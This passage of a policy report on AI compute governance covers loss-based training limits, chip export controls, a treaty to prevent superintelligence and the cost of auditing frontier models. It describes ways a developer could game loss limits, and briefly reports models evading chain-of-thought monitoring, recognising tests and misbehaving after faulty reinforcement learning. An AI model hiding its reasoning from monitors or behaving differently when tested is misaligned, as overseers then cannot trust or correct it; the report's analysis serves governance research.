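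A company could avoid a spending trigger by splitting itself into several firms, unless the law counted affiliates together, or by relabelling its research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider relabelling in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the total compute a company uses to make its models more capable, which requires deciding what belongs in the total. Counting all of the company's work would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research. They would exempt some safety work, product development and outside access, and when in doubt they would count an activity as capabilities work. A spending trigger would need similar accounting rules.

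Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended combining training compute with developer size, by applying a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only to models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. If it does, competitors' models are more likely to be above 10^26 FLOP already. The combined trigger would exempt the small lab and the start-ups that David Sacks feared a 10^25 threshold would cover.

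### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. Developers would then set the next limit and milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

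The proposal would stop a developer from going further, whereas the other three triggers would usually impose duties such as testing and reporting. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the case that they are safe, before anyone first uses one.

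There may be little time to agree on this. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham calculated that loss has recently been falling by 0.156 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after about four months.

Pachocki had several reasons for choosing loss. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model might first learn to do something dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment in which Cotra called loss a natural metric for tracking and limiting progress.

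### Why loss reflects efficiency

Training compute is an input, while loss is a result. Let *F* be the FLOP in a training run and *g* the efficiency gain since some reference year. The scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used for small-budget models then becomes

L = 1.7 + 1070 / (g × F)^0.155

Last year's best model has *g* = 1 and *F* = 10^26. If the small lab's savings all come from better pre-training, its model has *g* = 10 and *F* = 10^25. The product *gF* is the same, so both models have a loss of about 1.80, even though the lab's model used a tenth of the FLOP. With last year's methods, 10^25 FLOP would have given a loss of 1.84.

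Kaplan accepts this advantage. According to 机器之心, he wrote in his reply of December 4 that rapid algorithmic progress had made total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss. He thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, though compute would remain perhaps its most important resource because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning also use it.

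Pachocki's limits would not affect the small lab, because they concern models better than any yet released, and the lab's model only matches last year's best. A government could instead set a legal threshold at the loss of last year's best model, which would cover the lab if its pre-trained model were equally good. But the lab might have used distillation or more reinforcement learning to match last year's test scores with a weaker pre-trained model, whose loss could be too high for the threshold to apply.

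### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 could have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable despite its higher loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

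These scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, which also uses internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that they therefore aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. GPT-4o and o3 can still be compared with each other because Anthropic scored both on the same scale.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar concern about laws that assume progress comes from larger pre-training runs. Caputo wrote it when companies were turning to reasoning at inference time and pre-training seemed to be stalling. OpenAI's pre-training losses have since fallen quickly, so a rule that ignored pre-training would also miss much of the progress.

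If closed models behave like the open-weight ones Ivanov studied, a limit on loss would slow progress to about half its current pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov thinks that might still be worthwhile. However, the figure comes from a period when nobody limited loss, and developers who could no longer improve pre-training would probably put more effort into the later stages.

### How a developer could raise its loss

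A developer under a limit would want to make its loss look worse without making its products worse, and Kaplan thinks this would be easy. The developer could change how the learning rate decays near the end of pre-training, add a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. None of these changes would necessarily reduce the model's ability after reinforcement learning.

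A developer could easily use a crude trick to raise its model's measured loss without making the model worse for customers. It could make the model give 3% of the probability to a nonsense token at every step and scale down the rest in proportion. The probability of each correct token would fall to 97% of what it was, so the loss would rise by −ln(0.97), or about 0.03, which is the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's better unreleased model. The ranking of the real tokens would stay the same, and the developer could block the nonsense token when customers use the model.

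An auditor would probably notice this trick. The changes Kaplan describes are harder to detect because a developer could have honest reasons for making them. He argues that customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it would barely hurt the developer. To lower its model's score on a broad index like the ECI, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

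Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although a developer could easily sabotage its own result on a given dataset. So loss may work fairly well among companies that want the agreement to succeed, but it would be much weaker as a legal limit on a company that wanted to get around it.

### Whether a limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that the limit could push developers toward a more dangerous kind of training. They could take a smaller pre-trained model and apply far more reinforcement learning to it, or even move some next-token prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

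If a practice environment used in reinforcement learning rewards the wrong thing, more training can worsen the resulting bad behavior. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at around the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior:

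| Model, from weakest to strongest pre-training | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan suggests that stronger pre-trained models generalize better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four models to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior. The comparison also doesn't test his main worry, because it varies the pre-trained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would compare the behavior of two models that reached the same final ability, one through stronger pre-training and the other through more reinforcement learning.

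OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. A stronger pre-trained model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found this effect as loss fell and reported some decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. But the models that do the monitoring improve with pre-training too, and Kaplan considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. No published evidence settles which danger grows faster.

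A pause in pre-training also wouldn't stop research. Lorica notes that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train, so models' abilities might jump after the pause. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same problem and prefers caps on compute. A company-wide cap like the one Westover and Sheffield describe would slow research as well as training runs.

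### Why the companies' losses aren't comparable

The losses of Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) don't show which model is better at predicting text, because the two companies use different units and different test data (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The units differ because of the tokenizer. Anthropic's splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is usually easier to predict. For a fairer comparison, researchers can divide by the length of the text:

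loss per character = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ number of characters

Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.50 per token. Each has a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character, so they predict the passage equally well. A rule prohibiting models with a loss below 0.7 per token would stop the second model and allow the first.

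Davidmanheim complained that others had to explain why the proposed rule needed adjusting to be fair to Anthropic. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment would be easy. Ivanov made the adjustment for open-weight models.

The difference in test data is harder to fix. Some text is much more predictable than other text, so the companies would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on. An independent body would have to keep it secret, replace it from time to time and run each company's pre-trained model on it. This is technically simple, but it would give outsiders access to models that companies normally protect closely.

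### What Kaplan proposes

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished model. Developers would track overall ability after training, with an index such as the ECI, and test internally how well a model can evade monitoring. They would also measure how much AI speeds up their own AI research and how much of that work still involves people. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

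He links these measures to an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait some days before using it for research on more capable AI, to give evaluators time to examine it. Amodei had announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

Kaplan's plan covers reinforcement learning, but it gives later warning than Pachocki's because testers can measure the overall score only once the model exists. The score also depends on how testers run the model. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A binding limit would need an independent tester and fixed rules for reasoning time and tools.

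Under such rules, a limit on overall ability would apply equally to the small lab's model and last year's best, whether the lab had saved compute in pre-training, through distillation or with reinforcement learning. But Kaplan designed his plan for frontier companies that have agreed to give evaluators access. Evaluators could still test a small lab's model if the lab published its weights, but they might never learn of a model that was kept private.

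## Chip controls and limits agreed between states

A government may never learn of a model that a lab keeps private, but the lab still needs chips to train it, and hardware controls apply to those chips before the model exists. The erosion argument's fifth premise is that such controls reach only those who use a lot of compute. Whether that is true of hardware controls depends on how small a cluster the rules cover. Governments and researchers have suggested limits from about 100,000 chips down to 16.

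### How the controls are meant to work

Under export controls, a company needs a government license to send certain chips to certain countries or buyers. US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed. Officials normally refuse licenses for the fastest chips and the most sensitive buyers, a policy called "presumption of denial".

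*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls don't by themselves show where a chip goes after the sale or who rents time on it. Customer checks address the renting by requiring a cloud provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing power for, much as a bank does. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they could add up each customer's use and give a warning when it nears a legal limit, without seeing the customer's code or data.

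Software that reads power and network measurements can also distinguish AI training from other work. It was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Each provider sees only its own records, so a customer who uses several providers may look small to each of them.

Governments can also keep a register of large clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. For stricter control, governments could send inspectors or require chips with built-in meters that count operations and shut the chip down at a licensed amount. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they offer little protection against tampering by the chip's owner.

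Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Even if the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls only 3× a year, it would fall at least 400-fold in that time. So designers would have to plan for much smaller clusters than those that matter today.

### US chip rules for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, President Trump announced an exception for Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. Approved Chinese customers could buy it if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

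The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now reviews applications for chips of this class individually. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. Applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are still subject to a presumption of denial.

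The US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips by May 2026, but in July a senior official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. China's government also limits imports, approving them case by case, and each company has to keep most of its US allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

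Even the small deliveries matter. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about 290 days.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia halted these sales in mid-November. The company had an acting chief executive at the time. The halt may not last, because Jensen Huang, who had long argued against giving up the Chinese market, returned as chief executive later that month. US rules still allow the sales.

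That same week, the government tightened a different part of the system, its controls on Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires exporters to get a license to supply a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

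It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. US companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Congress held hearings on smuggling in early December. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

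Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, in one data center or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform almost 10^25 FLOP in a year, or complete DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. A Chinese company can rent slightly less than the 12 million TPP threshold without triggering the new license requirement.

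### Staying ahead and keeping an ability out of reach

The two US rules of 2026 have different stated aims. The January rule is meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so it concerns relative compute. The November rule is meant to keep China from training and running models that could, for example, help it develop weapons of mass destruction. This aim concerns absolute compute, because it depends on whether China has enough to train and run such models, regardless of how much the United States has.

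Better efficiency doesn't by itself undermine the relative aim. Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and everyone's methods become three times as efficient. Both sides' effective compute triples, so the ratio stays ten to one.

The gains may be unequal. Distillation helps the follower more, while innovations that work best in large training runs help the leader more. A lead of a given ratio also equals less time when progress is faster. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12.6-fold a year (4.2× from larger runs and 3× from better methods), a tenfold lead equals about 11 months. If methods instead improve 10× a year, it equals about 7 months.

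Efficiency does erode the absolute aim. Suppose an ability takes *R* FLOP today, a developer can carry out *C* FLOP a year, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The ability comes within the developer's yearly budget after *t* years:

t = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(r)

A company with 10,000 H200s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would come within that yearly total in 1.9 years, or in 11 months at 10× a year, even if the company never received another chip. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead for as long as governments enforce them, but they only delay when the company gains a particular ability.

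### A treaty that limits training

A treaty could aim to prevent anyone from gaining a particular AI capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

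The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. These are the main limits:

| Activity | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
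| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research toward more capable general AI, or that would make cheating harder to detect | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The upper threshold is low enough to prohibit another DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose it cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because methods will have improved by the time any agreement takes effect.

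To enforce the limits, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for the ones already sold, using company records, power data, intelligence agencies and inspections. Older chips would still matter, even though new ones will soon outnumber them and would be much easier to monitor alone, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 20,000 chips are enough for a dangerous training run, that many unmonitored chips would be dangerous whether they were 1% or 0.01% of the world's supply.

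The ban on research exists because of efficiency gains. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks threefold each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, and to less than a single chip after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. They also worry that one new design could suddenly bring two years' worth of ordinary gains with little warning.

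The treaty prohibits this research itself, because limiting chips would not stop it. Peter Barnett, who helped design the treaty, estimated earlier in 2025 that a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations he studied. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

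### What 16 chips can do

The treaty leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster can carry out this much training in a year:

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

A cluster at the size limit would need five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is a good safeguard against training runs that large. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a developer needs approval, in about 18 days. To detect unapproved training between those two levels, the treaty would depend on developers reporting themselves or on someone informing on them.

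An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today needs about 50 times the cluster's yearly budget. The formula above gives the time until it fits:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the ability fits in the yearly budget |
| --- | --- |
| 3× | 3.6 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 1.0 year |

The training run would then take another year. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If chip prices keep falling at their recent rate, the same computing power will cost about $120,000 after 3.6 years, so many small companies could afford it.

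The research ban is meant to slow the rate of progress in the first column. If it cut that rate to 1.5× a year, the wait would be almost ten years.

The calculation leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB), so 16 have 1,280 GB. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, which limits the model to 80 billion parameters. That is enough for a conventional model trained on this budget, which should have about 41 billion parameters by the Chinchilla rule. But some of the efficiency gains come from mixture-of-experts models, which need far more memory. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need more than 10,000 GB.

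It also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If efficiency doubles only every 13 months, as Forethought calculated for runs held at a small fixed size, the wait is about six years. Other factors left out of the estimate would shorten the wait. Training at 8 bits instead of 16 would double the compute budget, which would save about seven and a half months if efficiency triples each year. Distillation could save more, and several small clusters working together would have a larger compute budget than one.

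### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would leave governments unable to impose a treaty like this if they later decided they needed one. He lists 15 and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued algorithmic progress | Too many existing chips to track | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
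| New kinds of AI, or inference scaling, that need less training compute | Chip production too widespread to track | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small sites | States refusing international inspection |
| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Lack of credible penalties |
| Release of AI that can survive and spread without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
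| | A more divided world, or war between the US and China | |

The reversible developments mostly concern decisions that people can change. The almost irreversible ones are new knowledge or software, which people can copy indefinitely. Hardware is in between because governments could in principle find and collect the chips, at great expense.

Several of these developments make others worse. Better algorithms are more dangerous if thousands of chips are already untracked, because the owners of those chips can do more with them. Governments could respond to training spread across small sites by lowering the cluster limit or by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, but either would mean monitoring more people.

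Barnett's ratings are judgments, and he gives no dates. He argues that nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict a model's capabilities before its developer trains it. He therefore concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that a particular measure is needed now, so his argument may not persuade a government that doubts the danger.

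### Why running a model is harder to restrict than training one

Both the treaty and Barnett's plan are meant to prevent dangerous models from existing, because controlling their use would be much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The largest open models have about 1,000 GB of weights, which fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

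Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because developers make many copies and save earlier versions during ordinary training. A government could destroy every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model once the weights were public.

His definition of a dangerous model is broad enough to include one that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, even if it could do no great harm itself. Such a model could find more efficient algorithms just by running, which would weaken the limits on training and make restrictions on human researchers much less useful. If today's models can already do this, a treaty that freely allowed their use would be too weak. Governments would have to check what people run on even small clusters, or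 allow only approved models.

### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to increase them by a further 75% in 2026. Data centers could still earn money by running existing models, but many investors are counting on better ones. Barnett expects restraint to require greater sacrifices as businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI.

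The treaty would also be intrusive, because inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to monitored chips, some of which may be at secret military sites. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles and their launchers are much easier to count than small clusters. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and use about 22 kilowatts, so no satellite could identify them.

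A government could abuse its power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a company that built superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any inspection system would. This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for anyone else the treaty means a definite loss of privacy in exchange for protection from a danger that might not arise.

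Leaving the chips in place is also risky because a country that quit the treaty could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories might add a decade to that country's preparations, but people would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and the threat of penalties. The penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force.

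Neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this, as Scher and colleagues accept. Governments bargain over even ordinary export controls. AsiaOne reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department held off restricting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. Barnett lists refusal to allow inspections as reversible, but many of the other developments would make states more likely to refuse.

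Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that build confidence and adding the limits in stages. Barnett recommends steps that governments could take without a treaty, such as finding existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and keeping chip-making equipment in a few countries. He would also steer small customers toward renting chips instead of buying them. That would keep the hardware in large data centers that inspectors can find, but governments would rely more on cloud providers to know who their customers are.

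## What it costs to run and test a frontier model

Cheaper compute should help universities, non-profits and regulators test models if compute is their main constraint and the amount needed for good tests doesn't grow faster than its price falls. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen very fast. But auditors usually want to test the newest model on tasks that challenge it, and that hasn't become cheaper. For the longest tasks, most of the money is spent on people.

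### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They took token prices from Internet Archive copies of the Artificial Analysis website, saved between April 2024 and October 2025. They took each model's score and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's benchmark records. Multiplying the number of tokens by their price gives the cost of running the whole benchmark once.

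The price per token can be a misleading measure of what a model costs to use. A reasoning model may have a lower price per token than an older model but cost more to use because it writes many more tokens. The cost of running a whole benchmark reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens.

The team studied three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. GPQA had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

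log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

Here *t* is the date in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β2* is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. If it is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. What remains is the set of models that a buyer who cared only about this benchmark would consider. These are the yearly falls in price:

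| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in prices at 5× to 10× a year. The interval for SWE-bench is wide enough to include no fall at all.

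The last two columns are estimates of technical progress alone. A company can cut the price of a closed model by accepting a smaller profit, but anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. The team then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year. That leaves about 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency, meaning the reduction in computation needed to answer a question of a given difficulty. Ho and colleagues had estimated about the same rate for pre-training.

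The 3× rate depends heavily on leaving out the models that offered poor value. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that many developers were aiming for speed or for other abilities. If so, the 3× rate is less relevant to an auditor, who has to test a particular model at whatever price its developer charges, than to a customer, who can switch to whichever model offers the best value.

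Prices also fell at very different rates across ability levels, by 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7× in the lowest. The price of closed models that scored between 40% and 60% dropped suddenly, probably because of competition, since open-weight models showed no such drop. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of 10× to 1,000× a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting all the tokens a model uses, covering a later period and including many more models.

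### Prices in 2026

Prices for a given ability have kept falling since that study. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for physical tasks, reports a comparison of Claude models controlling a simulated robot after testers had moved objects from their usual positions. Opus 5 succeeded 91% of the time at about $60 a task. The newer Opus 5.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time at $18, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 98.8% of the time at $12, about a fifth of what Opus 5 cost.

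Developers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. An agent sends most of the same text back to the model at each step, and developers charge much less for this stored text. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of changes in data, lists the prices of four models. The last column applies them to an invented run of 2 million tokens, of which 1.6 million are stored text, 300,000 are new input and 100,000 are output:

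| Model | New input, per million tokens | Stored input | Output | Cost of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $5.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | $2.12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.059 | $1.20 | $0.30 |

Output accounts for a twentieth of the tokens but more than half the cost for the three American models. Running 1,000 such tests would cost about $300 with MiniMax's model and $5,300 with GPT-5.5, about 17 times as much.

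### Why the newest model isn't cheaper to test

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at what it cost to run each benchmark on new models as they came out, regardless of their scores. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, and the cost of running GPQA rose. Over the same period, the price of reaching any given score fell several-fold a year.

The price per token is one possible reason. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 costs three to four times as much per token. But Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in late 2025, so new models don't always cost more per token.

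The number of tokens matters more. Developers get the best results from reasoning models by letting them write more before they answer. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do has to pay for the highest reasoning setting. A low setting would be cheaper, but a model that fails a test there might still succeed for a determined user with more money.

Tasks are also getting longer. A science question requires one answer, while an agent that repairs software may read dozens of files, run tests and start again several times. Auditors can't keep relying on short questions, because the best models now answer nearly all of them correctly.

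### What whole evaluations have cost

Testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs a median of about $800 in model usage charges, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The leaderboard is a public comparison of agents that records the cost of each run. *EarlyEval* (2026) collects figures for software tasks, which range from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for a single pass.

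*ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on small AI research projects, so running it also means paying for the chips the agents use for their experiments. In *Video2World* (2026), agents write a working simulation of a scene from a video.

| Evaluation | What it covers | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One agent, eight benchmarks | About $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
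| SWE-bench Multimodal | One pass, most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| ResearchGym | One agent, all tasks | Over $300, plus about $360 for chips | *ResearchGym* |
| LIBERO-10 (simulated robot tasks) | Six models, three reasoning settings, 1,800 attempts | $4,936 | *When the World Is the Test Suite* |
| Video2World | Nine agents, 222 tasks | About $9,700, plus 286 chip-hours | *Video2World* |

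A few expensive models can account for most of the cost of a test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 cost about $14 per task in *Video2World* and together made up 63% of the total, while the small, fast models cost less than $2. The chips that checked the results added little. Their 286 hours would cost less than $600 even at $2 an hour, the rent that DeepSeek assumed for a faster chip.

These are moderate sums for a company or a government, but they usually cover only one run of a benchmark. Researchers have to repeat the run to learn how much luck affected the score, and *EarlyEval* points out that developing an agent can take dozens of runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small academic groups struggle to pay for studies that compare many models or use several benchmarks.

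Evaluators can test agents with less compute. *EarlyEval* trains a program to predict from the first steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies whether a small selection of tasks can stand in for a whole benchmark. Both approaches suit ranking models but are riskier in a safety audit, because a rare and dangerous action might come late in a run or in an omitted task.

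### The parts of an audit bill

An audit has other costs besides the use of the model:

audit cost = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + human comparison + staff + hosting

Human comparison means paying people to do the same tasks, to show how a model's score compares with what a skilled person can do. Staff set up the tests and check the results. Hosting is a cost when auditors run the model on chips they own or rent.

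As an illustration, take 200 tasks with 5 runs each, 2 million tokens a run and an average price of $10 per million tokens:

200 × 5 × 2 million × ($10 ÷ 1 million) = $20,000

Each run costs $20. That is more than a run with so much stored text would cost at the 2026 prices above, but close to what some tests of the newest models have cost. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that GPT-6 Astra's attempts at one exam for robot-controlling agents cost $27.10 on average.

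Now suppose the price per token falls fivefold, but harder tasks and longer reasoning use ten times as many tokens. The auditor's bill doubles to $40,000, though it would have been $200,000 at the old price.

The human comparison is much larger. If each task takes a person 8 hours, and three people do each task at $100 an hour, the cost is

200 × 3 × 8 × $100 = $480,000

That is 24 times the original bill for using the model, and better chips don't reduce it. The 4,800 hours are also more than two years of work for one person.

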